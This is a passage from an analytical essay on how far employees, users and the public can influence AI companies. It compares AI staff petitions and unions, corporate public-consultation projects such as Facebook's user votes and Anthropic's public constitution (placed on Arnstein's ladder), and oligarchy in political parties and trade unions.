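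The Court distinguished decisions that directly concern employment, such as work rules and the order of layoffs, from those that affect it only indirectly, such as the choice of "product type and design". An employer need not bargain over the indirect kind, and the release of an AI model is very likely a choice about a product. When a decision eliminates jobs but depends on whether the business is profitable, as in the nursing home case, an employer must bargain only if the benefit to labour relations outweighs the burden on the business.

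| Demand | Britain, after an order for recognition | United States, with a recognised union |
|---|---|---|
| Higher pay | The employer must negotiate | The employer must negotiate |
| A right to refuse military work | Only if the employer agrees to discuss it | Arguable, as a work rule |
| An end to a military contract | Only if the employer agrees to discuss it | Probably only its effects on jobs |
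| A later release date for a model | Only if the employer agrees to discuss it | Probably only its effects on working conditions |

Many American employees who want to influence a product still do so by petition. In November 2026 more than 500 Google employees signed a petition by the Alphabet Workers Union, which Google doesn't recognise. They asked the company to let schools turn off AI features without losing access to its search engine. School districts in New York, Los Angeles and Chicago were already considering other search engines, according to Engadget's *Employees call out Google over AI Search in schools*. If Google agrees to the change, it may be hard to tell whether it was responding to its staff or its customers.

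### Pacing the Frontier

Chief executives signed "Pacing the Frontier", a July 2026 staff petition about the speed of AI development, and companies endorsed it. An employee is unlikely to lose her job over a petition her boss has also signed. But she also has nobody left to persuade, and the executives still decide what the petition means in practice.

Dario Amodei probably did agree with some of the petition. He had argued for regulation before it existed, and a chief executive may sincerely want to slow down while fearing that competitors won't. If a petition asks the whole industry to slow down together, he can sign it in good faith and change nothing until his rivals do. His signature is therefore weak evidence that the staff have influenced him.

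Amodei's essay of 12 September, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, was more specific, calling for outside evaluators embedded in the companies, coordination across the industry and cooperation between governments. Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for others, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. By October OpenAI was still finalising contracts with outside assessors.

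The companies seem to have accepted their staff's aim but kept control over how to carry it out. They can choose the evaluators, decide what the evaluators may see and set their start date. A commitment that staff could hold them to would include a deadline, some consequence for missing it, and the evaluators' right to publish. If Anthropic and OpenAI give evaluators full access and let them publish what they find, the petition will deserve some of the credit, though Jacob Coxon's resignation and the attack on Hugging Face also came before the promises.

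### The Brockman donation

Staff pressure reportedly had a more definite result at OpenAI, where its president, Greg Brockman, is said to have cancelled a planned $25 million political donation after employees objected. Lovely (2026) used internal Slack messages to describe the politics inside the company in *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down*. His account begins on 1 June 2026, when the chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, showed employees a preview of a blog post on AI policy and politics.

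If the reports are right, this is better evidence of influence than Pacing the Frontier, because Brockman had wanted to do something specific and then did not do it. The donation was also an easy target. It was a yes-or-no decision for one person, cancelling it saved him money, and OpenAI didn't have to delay a model or turn away a customer. Other pressures may have contributed, since a political donation by a company's president can also embarrass the company in front of regulators and investors. The episode suggests that OpenAI's employees can make an executive's politics too awkward to continue, but it doesn't show whether they could do the same to a profitable product.

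### Scott Alexander's case for AI unions

The writer Scott Alexander argues on his blog, Astral Codex Ten, that safety-minded employees who stay at AI companies should organise, though he doesn't think they need official recognition. A legally recognised union can make the company bargain, but it also has to concentrate on workplace matters. He prefers informal groups that rely on the right to concerted activity, and says employees could call theirs a research council if "union" sounds too hostile. The Coalition of Concerned AI Staff already supports interested employees and is looking into ways to do more.

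His main claim is that these workers hardly need the law. Baristas need legal protection when they organise because a coffee chain can replace them, but top AI researchers are so scarce that if a dozen threatened to leave, the company would want to negotiate regardless of what the law required. If they struck over an issue unrelated to their workplace, they would lose their protection against dismissal, but he thinks a company would not dare to dismiss dozens of them at once.

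The strongest evidence that staff can gain leverage by threatening to leave is the November 2023 letter in which OpenAI employees threatened to follow Altman to Microsoft, after which the board gave way. At DeepMind, the union's supporters say that management is so worried about losing people that it has made no layoffs in years, and that it has been "timid" about opposing them. Striking has an advantage over resigning because strikers can return to work and strike again.

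OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in October 2026, even though each had rare skills and the dismissals were bound to attract publicity. Alexander says the accusations against them now seem to be false, but the public evidence cannot establish that. A company is hurt most by losing the people who improve its next model. Safety researchers may be just as hard to replace, but a company can often release products without them, at least for a while. The employees most willing to strike over safety may therefore be the ones management could most easily do without.

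A company can negotiate separately with employees who are hard to replace. Suppose 12 researchers threaten to stop work, and management offers the four most important ones a raise and a promise to consider their concerns. If those four accept, the other eight lose most of their bargaining power. Unions were invented partly to prevent this, but an informal council has no contract or strike fund to hold its members together. A council limited to people who can afford to lose their jobs would also be small, and management could say that it represents nobody else.

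Alexander's legal advice is mostly sound but a little optimistic. He suggests that two employees standing behind an "OpenAI Safety Union" sign would be enough. The sign would help show that they acted together, but their action would also have to be connected with their work, as the television technicians learned. He proposes several demands that might qualify, such as more safety staff, whistleblower protection and outside audits. He also thinks self-improving AI is a natural union issue because it would take over researchers' jobs, and that it might attract colleagues who don't worry about the end of the world.

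That might well bring in more members, but it could change what the group wants. People who join to protect their jobs may be content with generous severance pay or more shares, and a company worth over a trillion dollars can afford both. *First National Maintenance* also encourages this kind of settlement, since it entitles a union to negotiate over what people are paid after a decision but often not over the decision itself. The public would gain nothing if the researchers were paid well to let the automation go ahead.

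Alexander's most original idea is that unions at rival companies could make agreements their employers can't. He imagines that OpenAI tells its staff to build a model whose reasoning is harder to monitor, because Anthropic will otherwise do so. OpenAI's union could ask Anthropic's whether it would strike if Anthropic built such a model. If so, neither company would need to fear the other. American competition law gives unions an exemption that companies don't have, but in 1941 the Supreme Court said that it covers a union as long as the union acts in its own interest and does not combine with non-labour groups. In 1945 the court ruled against electrical workers in New York who had worked with manufacturers and contractors to shut out competitors. A pact that both chief executives had quietly encouraged would look similar. Alexander admits that his example "may straddle the border of legality",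 but expects that any penalty would be weak and the publicity welcome, though employees who had to pay for lawyers might disagree.

He also makes a more modest argument that may be the best one. Companies find it hard to make believable promises about safety because nobody inside can enforce them. A staff group that checked whether management had kept its word, and protested if it hadn't, would help honest executives as well as restrain dishonest ones. It would need members whom management could not easily dismiss and access to the facts, but not a strike or a right to bargain. Some employees at Anthropic, where staff are said to trust the founders more than elsewhere, are interested in organising for a related reason. A DeepMind employee told Steinhorn that they worry about governance changes that would centralise power.

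### Automation

Alexander accepts that researchers' leverage may not last. He writes that self-improving AI could start to make them obsolete as soon as next year, and the DeepMind organisers give a similar reason for acting now. Strikes work by stopping work, so they have less effect when AI systems do more of the research. If half the researchers at a company strike, output falls by about half when people do all the research, but by only 20% when AI systems do 60% of it and keep running, because the strikers account for half of the remaining 40%.

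A strike could cause a larger loss if all other work depends on what people still do. When AI systems write most of the code, a few people may have to check it and decide what to try next, and for a time they could stop everything by striking. Sofia Liguori, the engineer who left DeepMind over its military work, told Steinhorn that these systems need "continuous maintenance and people working on them". But a company that foresaw this would have good reason to automate the checking too. It would be unwise for the company to rush that automation because of a strike.

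Employees who have leverage now could use it to get terms that outlast it. In Britain, once the Central Arbitration Committee has ordered an employer to recognise a union, the employer normally has to wait three years before applying to end recognition. British collective agreements usually take legal effect through individual employment contracts. If Google agreed to write a right to refuse military work into those contracts, the right could also remain after the union weakened, though it would protect only people Google still employed.

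## Public consultation by technology companies

Unlike employees, the billion or so people who use AI products can't go on strike. Companies sometimes ask them for their opinions, and the answers can be genuine. But the company sets the question, and it normally also picks the participants, summarises the answers and decides whether to act on them. It can therefore consult thousands of people without giving any of them power over a decision.

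### Arnstein's ladder

In the 1960s the American government paid cities to rebuild poor neighbourhoods and expected them to involve the residents. Sherry Arnstein had been the housing department's chief adviser on citizen participation in one of these programmes, Model Cities. In *A Ladder of Citizen Participation* (1969), she sorted what the cities did into eight rungs by how much power residents gained. She called the bottom two non-participation, the next three tokenism and the top three citizen power.

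| Rung | What residents get | One of Arnstein's examples |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Manipulation | Seats on a rubber-stamp committee | Committees that officials used to promote urban renewal |
| 2. Therapy | Treatment for their supposed failings | Childcare classes for a father whose baby had died after a hospital sent it home |
| 3. Informing | Facts, with no way to respond | A technical talk on playground costs in Providence |
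| 4. Consultation | A chance to give opinions | Surveys and public hearings |
| 5. Placation | Some influence, but officials still decide | A few hand-picked poor people on a city board |
| 6. Partnership | A negotiated share of decisions, under rules neither side can change alone | Five of eleven seats and a veto over plans in Philadelphia |
| 7. Delegated power | The dominant say over a programme | Eleven of 21 seats in New Haven |
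| 8. Citizen control | Full charge of a programme | A farmers' cooperative in Alabama with an elected board |

New Haven's residents started with much less power. At a public meeting about the city's application for a federal grant, officials asked for a show of hands on whether people wanted a health clinic, which an observer compared to asking who favours motherhood. The residents already had an association, and they demanded control. They got a corporation that received $110,000 of the city's $117,000 planning grant. Of the first 75 cities in the programme, only about 15 shared significant power, and in all but one of those the residents had forced the city to negotiate.

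Arnstein's ladder ranks participation by how much power participants have, and participation on a low rung can still lead to a good decision. In Denver, for example, planners wanted to teach residents to avoid overpriced local shops. The residents explained that those shops gave them credit and cashed their cheques, and the two sides agreed to create new credit institutions instead. Arnstein called the ladder a simplification and said the real world might have 150 rungs.

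### Facebook's votes

In February 2009, Facebook changed its terms of service in a way that seemed to let it keep users' content forever. After protests, it withdrew the change and promised to let users vote on any future change that attracted enough comments. The result would be binding if at least 30% of users voted, and advisory otherwise.

| Vote | Votes cast | Votes needed | Share of the votes needed |
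|---|---|---|---|
| April 2009 | More than 600,000 | 60 million | About 1% |
| June 2012 | 342,632 | At least 270 million | About 0.1% |
| December 2012 | 668,872 | About 300 million | 0.2% |

About three-quarters of voters in 2009 supported the new terms, and Facebook adopted them. Researchers had already called the vote "democracy theatre" meant to ward off criticism. Facebook's general counsel, Ted Ullyot, said that the company would lower the 30% turnout threshold, according to ITPro's *Facebook vote confirms new terms despite low turnout*, but three years later it was still 30%. During the June 2012 vote, a commentary from the Oxford Internet Institute pointed out that Facebook notified only the approximately two million people who followed its site governance page. If they had all voted, turnout would still have been about 0.2%.

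In November 2012 Facebook proposed to end the votes and to combine its users' data with data from Instagram, which it had bought that year. The Daily Dot reported that more than 20,000 comments triggered one last vote. This time Facebook emailed more than a billion users. Talking Points Memo's *Facebook Emailed More Than 1B Users About Governance Vote* reports that, in the audited result, 589,141 of the 668,872 votes (88%) were against the changes. With a billion users, turnout was 0.067%. Nearly 450 times as many people would have had to vote for the result to bind the company, and Facebook adopted its changes the day after the polls closed.

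Facebook notified hundreds of times as many people in December as in June, but the number of votes only about doubled, so poor publicity can't be the main reason for the low turnout. Most people don't want to read a privacy policy, and those who did read it could see that the vote would miss the threshold whether or not they voted. Facebook complained that the system rewarded "the quantity of comments over their quality", according to *Facebook vote ends experiment with democracy* (2012). This is a fair criticism of a rule based on counting comments, but Facebook could have changed the rule and kept the votes.

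Facebook's written rules put its users on the seventh rung of Arnstein's ladder, because a large enough majority could overrule management. In practice users were on the fourth rung, because the threshold was out of reach and the rules treated users who did not vote as if they had agreed to leave the decision to Facebook. The company could also abolish the arrangement unilaterally, which even the sixth rung rules out.

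### Anthropic's public constitution

In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit research group, asked members of the American public to write principles for a chatbot. Anthropic was already training its Claude models with Constitutional AI, a method in which a model picks whichever of two possible answers better fits a written principle. Developers use those choices to train the final model. Until this project, Anthropic's staff had written the list of principles, called the constitution.

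For *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024), Huang, Liao and colleagues recruited 1,002 adults who roughly matched the American population by age, gender, income and region. They left out people who knew nothing about generative AI, because such people had given poor data in a pilot. The invitation read "Help us pick rules for our AI Chatbot!", according to Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* (2023).

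Participants used Polis, an online platform where people vote on short statements and add their own. The researchers supplied the first 21 statements, and people had to vote on 30 before they could write one. Participants wrote 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The researchers removed duplicates, nonsense and insults, which left 275 statements. They also removed demands that a list of principles could not meet, such as requiring the AI to report illegal activity.

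To choose among the remaining statements, the researchers used software to sort participants into two groups with similar voting patterns. They scored each statement by multiplying the share of one group that agreed with it by the share of the other. A statement supported by everyone in the first group and 70% of the second scores 1 × 0.7 = 0.70, while one supported by 86% of each group scores 0.86 × 0.86 = 0.74. If the first group is twice as large as the second, the first statement has more support overall, 90% against 86%, but still scores lower. The researchers took the highest-scoring statements until they had 95 distinct ideas, the same number as in Anthropic's own constitution, which put the cut-off at about 0.72. Finally, they merged similar statements and reworded them as instructions. For example, "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful".

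*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) calls this process promising but describes it as a kind of majority rule. That description is only partly right, because the scoring let either group block a statement that the other strongly supported. But the scoring protected only the two groups that the software identified. If 5% of each group strongly objects to a statement, as members of the same small religious community might, it still scores about 0.90 and passes.

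The scoring method also favours statements that nearly everybody accepts. Few people want a disrespectful chatbot, just as few people in New Haven opposed a clinic. It is harder to decide what to do when two popular principles conflict, and Huang and colleagues admit that they left such conflicts to the model.

The researchers trained two models that were identical except for the constitution. The models did about equally well on tests of language and mathematics. On a test of social stereotypes, the model with the public constitution showed less bias in all nine categories, with a comparatively large improvement on disability. It was also more willing to answer some questions. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, it explained why scientists think the landing was real, while the other model refused to answer. None of the tests directly measured whether either model followed its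 constitution. Still, the public constitution did no obvious harm, so Anthropic had little basis for calling it unusable.

Very little of the public's input reached a product. Anthropic's *The Claude 3 Model Family*, published in March 2024, reports that the company added one principle from the consultation project, which tells Claude to be understanding of and accessible to people with disabilities. Most of the other principles were the same as in May 2023. About half of the public's ideas, or dozens in total, had no match in Anthropic's own list.

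In January 2026, Anthropic replaced the list with a long document that explains its reasoning, because it had come to think that models need to understand why a principle matters (Fortune, 2026). Anthropic said in its announcement that it had asked outside experts and earlier Claude models for feedback, but did not mention any public consultation. A thousand people could not have written such a document by voting on single sentences, but they could have commented on a draft.

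The public's answers determined most of the content for the experimental model, subject to the researchers' editing, but for the models that people use, the project was consultation, the fourth rung. Huang and colleagues write that the project did not cover the company's governance and could do harm by distracting people from it.

### OpenAI's grants, survey and commission

OpenAI's first attempt was the programme Democratic Inputs to AI. In May 2023 its non-profit offered ten grants of $100,000 each for experiments in letting the public help set rules for AI systems. It said the results would not be binding for the time being. In January 2024 OpenAI published what the ten teams had learned and announced a small team, Collective Alignment, to continue the work. The grants changed OpenAI's research on consultation but did not directly set a rule for ChatGPT. They are hard to place on the ladder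 because OpenAI had not put any decision to the public.

OpenAI's next project concerned its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. OpenAI said in February 2025 that it was running pilot studies with about 1,000 people, and in August it reported on a survey of more than 1,000 people around the world. According to OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), respondents largely agreed with the Model Spec, and the company made changes where they didn't. LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025), a secondary account, reports 80% agreement and mentions a change to the guidelines on political content.

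According to a summary on Longterm Wiki, OpenAI turned the disagreements into proposals, then adopted some, deferred others and rejected the rest as wrong in principle or impractical. This was consultation too, since OpenAI judged every proposal itself, but it released the data, so outsiders can compare what people wanted with what they got. OpenAI has been less open about the advice of its well-being council. It has said that projects like this survey "help keep humanity in control of how AI is used", which is doubtful when the company can overrule the results.

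The third project was a commission of well-known people that OpenAI named in April 2025. Goldman (2025) pointed out in *OpenAI taps high-profile advisors for its nonprofit* that OpenAI needed support at the time for its plan to end the non-profit's control of the business. Daniel Zingale, a former adviser to three Californian governors, led the commission. Its members were the labour and civil rights leader Dolores Huerta, the former media executive Monica Lozano, the political adviser Jack Oliver, and Robert Ross, who later joined the well-being council. OpenAI's board described the commission's task as gathering views on how OpenAI's philanthropy could address long-term problems.

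In July, the OpenAI Nonprofit Commission told OpenAI that AI was "too consequential" for a corporation alone to govern and that the non-profit should stay in control. This advice was inconvenient for OpenAI, though the commission's timing might suggest the bottom rung of Arnstein's ladder, where officials recruit respectable people to promote a plan. Newsday noted that the recommendations weren't binding. The commission's report, *Toward a People-First Future in The Age of Intelligence* (2025), also urged the non-profit to strengthen its independence and proposed a "Philanthropy Corps" of OpenAI researchers and others to help charities use AI.

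OpenAI did keep the non-profit in control, but it had announced that decision in May, two months before the report, after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. The commission may have argued for it privately beforehand. It more plausibly influenced OpenAI's funding for community groups, since the company announced a $50 million fund for non-profits and community organisations shortly after the report came out. The commission belongs on the fifth rung, placation, because its few hand-picked members could advise on any issue but had no power to make decisions.

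### Consultations in 2026

The largest recent effort comes from Meta, which has worked with Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab on several forums where people learn about a subject and discuss it before giving their opinions. Two of these forums brought together 1,500 people from six countries, according to Tech Policy Press. In a later forum, in November 2025, Meta, Microsoft, Oracle, PayPal, DoorDash and Cohere asked 503 people in India and the United States about AI agents. Stanford planned another forum, with more companies, for 2026 (Stanford FSI).

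Discussion helps with a problem that Arnstein noticed in ordinary surveys. Poor mothers kept telling researchers that they wanted playgrounds, but most didn't know what else was on offer. She thought they might have ranked playgrounds lower if they had known they could ask for free health insurance. Participants in the Stanford forums are better informed, but they still don't choose the subject. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* lists two guiding questions, on how people should use agents and where users see the most value in them, and the second would be equally useful for marketing.

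The companies have not asked these panels about the pace of AI development, although the public has views on it. *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now* (Austin, 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal poll in which 63% of Americans favoured pausing AI development and data-centre construction so that safeguards could be put in place. The newsletter demnext, in *Public deliberation can’t be an afterthought in AI governance*, says that Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI keep key questions off the agenda and treat participants' answers as advice. It also criticises the practice of filtering out people who know little about AI.

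*Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore, 2026) calls for a citizens' assembly independent of both AI companies and national governments. Noema's *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* favours such assemblies in principle but raises the concern that they would take too long, and suggests a worldwide online consultation through ChatGPT and similar services. An online consultation would be quick, but the companies would be hosting a vote on their own future, so someone else would have to write the questions and count the answers.

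### Why AI laboratories seldom ask

In *Going public*, Groves and colleagues (2023) studied how commercial AI laboratories understand public participation and the obstacles they face. They found that participation works well only when people have a clear idea of where an AI system will be used. Unlike a city rebuilding a neighbourhood, which knows who lives there, a company training a general-purpose model doesn't know whether a nurse, a schoolchild or an army will use it, so it is hard to decide whom to consult or what to ask them. This difficulty helps explain why companies ask about manners and fairness, which matter in nearly every use.

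A company knows quite a lot about some of its decisions, such as whether to offer erotica or sell a model to the military, and could consult people about them. But consultation takes time and money, and an unwelcome answer is awkward to ignore once the public has seen it.

*Participation is not a Design Fix for Machine Learning* (Sloane et al., 2020) warns against "participation-washing", in which a company makes a system look fairer than it is by pointing to the people who took part. The paper divides participation into work, consultation and justice. *Participation in the age of foundation models* (Suresh et al., 2024) gives examples of each. In participation as work, companies train models on people's data, sometimes without consent or pay. Consultation might mean a single focus group. Justice requires a long relationship in which a community helps decide whether and how to build a system.

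By this standard, all the company projects described here are consultation at best, because none of them let people say that a model should not exist. Whether they are also participation-washing depends on what the companies claim for them. Huang and colleagues mostly avoid the charge because they do not claim that 1,002 people expressed the will of the American public. Sloane and colleagues also propose a database of participation failures for designers to learn from, and Facebook's votes would belong in it.

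### Should a consultation bind the company?

Companies can reply that early experiments are meant to test methods, and that it would be reckless to promise to follow the results of an untested method. The participants in Anthropic's project cast an average of 38 votes each and could not discuss anything. They also would not be accountable if a rule turned out to be dangerous or illegal.

The companies are also right about turnout. Without the 30% threshold, 334,437 people could have won Facebook's last vote and set the privacy policy for a billion users. That is about one user in 3,000, and people who vote on privacy policies probably care about privacy much more than most users do.

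But a company can avoid the low turnout of open votes by choosing participants at random. A random sample of 1,000 people gives a result within about three percentage points of the population's opinion, 95% of the time. The online panels that companies use are less reliable, though far more representative than Facebook's voters. Anthropic and OpenAI both consulted about 1,000 people, so they can't cite turnout as a reason to treat the answers as only advisory.

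*Earning a Social License for Transformative AI* (Frazier, 2026) suggests a way to give a small group's choice some force. After three months of training, 100 randomly selected citizens would choose three constitutions for AI models. A company could ignore all three, but it would lose access to federal contracts. A company acting alone could take a more modest step and pick one narrow question that it is willing to leave to the public, publish it in advance, and promise to follow the answer or explain within a month why it won't.

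The argument that these consultations are early experiments weakens with time. Facebook ran its user votes for more than three years and then ended them. Anthropic showed in 2023 that a constitution written with public input could produce a working model, but it relied on experts for its next constitution.

Random selection has its own drawback, because the participants are strangers to one another. New Haven's residents could demand more than a show of hands because they were neighbours with an association, and Facebook's users at least found each other in the comments. A survey firm recruited the 1,002 people who wrote Anthropic's public constitution, and the researchers knew them only by random numbers. The participants had no organisation through which to object when Anthropic replaced its list of principles in 2026.

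## How a company differs from a mass-membership party

Unlike the people Anthropic surveyed, members of a political party have an organisation they can use to object. They pay dues, hold meetings and formally elect the leader. Party leaders have still found many ways to stop members from deciding much, which scholars have studied for over a century. Managers of AI companies can use several of these methods, but they have less need to because they never promised their staff a vote.

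### Michels and the German socialists

Robert Michels, a German-born sociologist, published *Political Parties* in 1911. His main case was the German Social Democratic Party (SPD), the first socialist party to reach a million members. He had belonged to it from 1902 to 1907, according to Jacobin's *Robert Michels Was a Flawed Theorist of Political Oligarchy* (2024). Conservative parties were openly run from the top, but the SPD claimed to be internally democratic and meant to govern Germany democratically too. Michels thought that if a few people ruled even the SPD, a few people would rule any organization.

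*Oligarchy* (Michels, 1970) reprints the main parts of his argument, which starts with size. Workers are weak on their own and have to organise, but ten thousand people can't meet every week to settle the details, so they delegate. At first they control their delegates closely. Early leagues of Italian farm workers required a chief to win four-fifths of the votes, and he could negotiate over wages only with written authority signed by every member. Some English unions chose delegates by rotation or by lot.

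That works while any member could do the job. As an organisation grows, the work comes to require knowledge of law, bookkeeping and public speaking, so members hand it to full-time officials. The SPD opened a school for these officials in Berlin in 1906. Of the 141 students in 1910–11, 52 already worked for the movement and 49 found a post in it straight after the course. The other 40 went back to manual work, which Michels noticed such people tended to resent. The school taught useful skills but also widened the gap between officials and everyone else.

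The officials now know more than the members and are better at politics. They also run the party's newspapers and can travel at its expense to put their case, as Drochon explains in *Robert Michels, the iron law of oligarchy and dynamic democracy*. In some SPD branches, the leaders took turns nominating one another as delegates to the party congress, and members often failed to notice. Leaders pressed colleagues they distrusted to publish only in party-controlled newspapers. When they could not suppress a youth movement, they took charge of it. They gave it a central committee with four members each from the party executive, the trade unions and the Young Socialists. Even if the four Young Socialists voted together, they needed three of the other eight members for a majority. Selznick would have called this formal co-optation.

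Finally, the officials' interests change. A former metalworker who edits a party newspaper would have to go back to the factory if the party collapsed, so he becomes wary of anything that might endanger it. Michels thought such people were sincere, not corrupt, and that they confused the party's survival with its purpose. He later used this to explain why Europe's socialist parties did not oppose the First World War.

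Leaders whom members can't easily replace can also threaten to resign. In May 1906, 24 of the 27 Italian socialist deputies resigned their seats after disagreeing with the rank and file over a general strike. All but three won re-election, and they returned in a stronger position. Michels wrote "Who says organization, says oligarchy", concluding that organisation itself gives the elected dominance over their electors.

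This became known as the iron law of oligarchy, and its critics have mostly disputed that oligarchy is inevitable. Max Weber, Michels's mentor, wrote to him in 1910 that leaders and members need not have opposed interests. Michels assumed that the workers wanted a revolution and that their cautious leaders were betraying them. But many members wanted better living conditions, so the leaders may have been representing them rather well. Drochon adds that Michels knew the party from Marburg, a university town whose branch included many printing workers. The printers deferred to educated men because they depended on them for books to print, while workers in Berlin were more defiant.

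Seymour Martin Lipset, an American sociologist, objected that Michels counted any separation between leaders and followers as a failure of democracy, a standard no representative could meet. Michels accepted that education and rivalry between leaders weaken oligarchy. His law is more believable as a tendency that some organisations resist.

### The printers who voted their leaders out

The International Typographical Union (ITU), which organised printers in North America, had two internal parties that competed for its offices, and members regularly voted out the people in power. Lipset wrote a student paper about it in 1943. He returned to the subject in the early 1950s with Martin Trow and James Coleman, and they published *Union Democracy* in 1956. They interviewed a sample of 434 printers in New York, as well as shop chairmen and the leaders of both parties. Lipset (1988) recalled that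 they sampled workshops instead of individuals so that they could compare similar men in different surroundings, such as a large shop and a small one. The surroundings made a large difference to how the men behaved.

The union's two-party system grew out of a clique and the people who resented it, and nobody designed it as a safeguard. According to Brewster's *Parties in the Printing Trades* (1922), supporters of the union's administration formed a secret society, the Wahneta, with its own ritual. Brewster took most of his account from a rival group's newspaper, though the Wahnetas' own paper had quoted it with approval.

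Levi, Olson and colleagues (2008), in *Union Democracy Reexamined*, list the conditions that Lipset and his co-authors thought had sustained it:

- Printers were skilled and well educated.
- Local branches had a good deal of autonomy, so an opposition could hold power somewhere while it was out of office nationally.
- Printers spent their free time together as well as their working hours, and argued about the union in both.
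- Incomes were fairly equal, and officials earned hardly more than members.

These conditions weakened each of the advantages that Michels thought officials had. A defeated president still knew how the union worked and could explain to members what his successor was doing. The opposition trained its own speakers and organisers. An officer who lost an election went back to a decent trade at similar pay, so he had less reason to cling to the job.

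It is hard to say which condition mattered most. AcaWiki's *Union democracy* points out that the book studies a single union and relies almost entirely on comparing two variables at a time, so it can't show how much each factor contributed. Another researcher returned to the union about thirty years later and found that it, too, had drifted towards oligarchy. Strauss (1991), in *Union Democracy*, writes that the union also failed a test of access for women and minorities.

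West Coast dockworkers in the United States have kept their union democratic for longer, without permanent parties. The International Longshore and Warehouse Union keeps officers' pay in line with members' pay, and defeated officers customarily return to the docks. A petition from 15% of members can force a vote on recalling an officer. Members have overruled their leaders on important questions. In 1971 they rejected the employers' offer against the advice of their president, Harry Bridges, and struck for 134 days, though they did not get the terms they wanted. But Bridges faced opponents in only two of his nineteen elections, and casual workers on the docks have no vote.

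Strauss suggests judging such a record by whether members can oppose their leaders without much harm to themselves. If they can, an uncontested election may only mean that they are satisfied. The dockworkers pass this test fairly well, because the union helps run the hiring hall and a critic can still get a shift the next morning.

### How Labour leaders contain their members

Formally, the annual conference of Britain's Labour Party directs the party's work. In *British Political Parties* (1955), Robert McKenzie argued that Labour's MPs and their leader held the real power, and that they had to hold it because MPs answer to millions of voters, not only to the much smaller party membership. That argument is still the best defence of nearly everything described below. In *The Labour Party Conference* (1978), Lewis Minkin attributed more influence to the conference and to the trade unions that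 cast most of its votes.

The Labour Party's dispute over nuclear weapons in 1960 and 1961 supports both of them. The 1960 conference voted for Britain to give up its nuclear weapons, but the leader, Hugh Gaitskell, refused to accept the result. He and his allies campaigned for a year, several unions changed sides, and the 1961 conference reversed the decision. Gaitskell could defy the members for a while, but he evidently thought he had to win them back.

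Leaders have usually tried to avoid such votes. Local parties and unions send in hundreds of overlapping motions, and officials help merge them into a few composite ones, which can turn a specific demand into a vague one. In 1997 the party moved most policy-making to a National Policy Forum that worked over several years. Local parties could then send the conference only "contemporary" motions, on matters too recent for the forum to have covered. Leaders wanted to protect themselves, but also to avoid the televised quarrels that had cost the party votes in the 1980s. The change also made it harder for members to force a debate that the leadership did not want.

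A leader can also give a prominent critic a job. Aneurin Bevan resigned from the government in 1951 over charges for false teeth and spectacles, and then led the party's left. Labour came close to expelling him in 1955. The following year, soon after the party conference elected Bevan treasurer, Gaitskell made him spokesman on foreign affairs. At the 1957 conference Bevan dismayed his followers by speaking against unilateral nuclear disarmament. He may have sincerely changed his mind, and his election as treasurer had given him standing that did not come from Gaitskell.

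Party critics who organise separately may face expulsion. The Militant tendency was a Trotskyist group inside Britain's Labour Party that had its own staff and money but described itself as the readership of a newspaper. Labour expelled five members of the paper's editorial board in 1983 and several leading supporters in Liverpool in 1986. Most parties would object to a second party inside their own, but leaders can apply that objection too broadly. In 2021 Labour banned four small left-wing groups and later expelled some people for supporting them before the ban.

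Nomination rules decide whom members may vote for. In 2015, candidates for Labour leader needed nominations from 15% of the party's 232 MPs, or 35. Jeremy Corbyn, a left-winger who had often voted against his own party, got 36, some of them from MPs who did not want him to win but thought members should have a wider choice. He won with 59.5% of the vote. In 2021, under Keir Starmer, the party raised the threshold to 20%. Under that rule, Corbyn would have needed 47 nominations in 2015 and would not have been on the ballot.

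Balloting every member can help a party leader contain the activists. Suppose a party has 10,000 members and only 1,000 of them, the activists, go to meetings. If 70% of the activists and 30% of the other members oppose the leader's plan, it loses by 700 to 300 at the meetings. In a postal ballot in which everyone votes, it wins by 6,600 to 3,400.

Something like this happened when Tony Blair wanted to drop Labour's constitutional commitment to common ownership. In October 1994 the conference narrowly voted to keep it. Many local parties then balloted their members, nearly all of those parties backed the change, and a special conference approved it the following April. In 1996 members voted on a draft election manifesto that they could not amend, and about 95% of those who voted approved it. The ballots were more democratic in that far more people took part, but people who vote alone at home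 can't propose an alternative.

Ballots can also produce results that the people who arrange them don't want. Labour introduced one vote per person for its leadership elections in 2014, partly to reduce the influence of union leaders, and Corbyn was the first to win under the new system. In June 2016 his MPs passed a motion of no confidence in him by 172 votes to 40. The party's executive then barred about 130,000 new members from voting in the next leadership election, and the Court of Appeal upheld its decision. But Corbyn's opponents could not cancel the election, and he won it with 62% of the vote.

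### The cartel party

Parties like the SPD, which relied on a large dues-paying membership, belong to a particular period. In *Changing Models of Party Organization and Party Democracy*, Katz and Mair (1995) contend that political scientists had mistaken this model for the standard and therefore saw every change in parties as a decline. They proposed a newer type, cartel parties, which collude with one another, become agents of the state and use its resources to ensure their collective survival. Katz (2016) explained in a lecture that the idea arose from data on party organisation in Western Europe from 1945 or 1960 to 1990.

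Public money is one such resource. A party that depends mainly on dues and volunteers has to keep its members reasonably happy, but one that relies on state subsidies and television needs them less. Power then moves towards the party's elected politicians and their paid advisers. Labour fits this only in part, because British parties get less public money than many other European parties and Labour still relies on unions, donors and members. But the theory explains why a party's members lose influence even when nobody changes the rules. Similarly, if an AI company can raise billions from investors and use its own models for more of its work, its employees have less bargaining power.

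### Party members and employees

| | Mass-membership party | AI company |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the leader's authority | Election by members, usually from candidates whom MPs have nominated | Appointment by the directors |
| Who may vote | Every eligible member, one vote each | Shareholders, according to the number and class of their shares; at some companies a foundation or trust |
| Removal of the leader | A contest that members decide | A vote of the directors, at any time |
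| Right to organise factions | Common, within rules that the leadership can tighten | None within the company's own rules, though labour law protects some joint action |
| Funding | Dues, unions, donors and often the state | Investors, lenders and customers |
| Access to information | Published accounts and open debates, though officials know more | Whatever management shares, beyond what the law makes it disclose |
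| Expulsion or dismissal | For breaking the rules, by a procedure that a court can review | Without a stated reason in most of the United States; for a fair reason in Britain, after a qualifying period |
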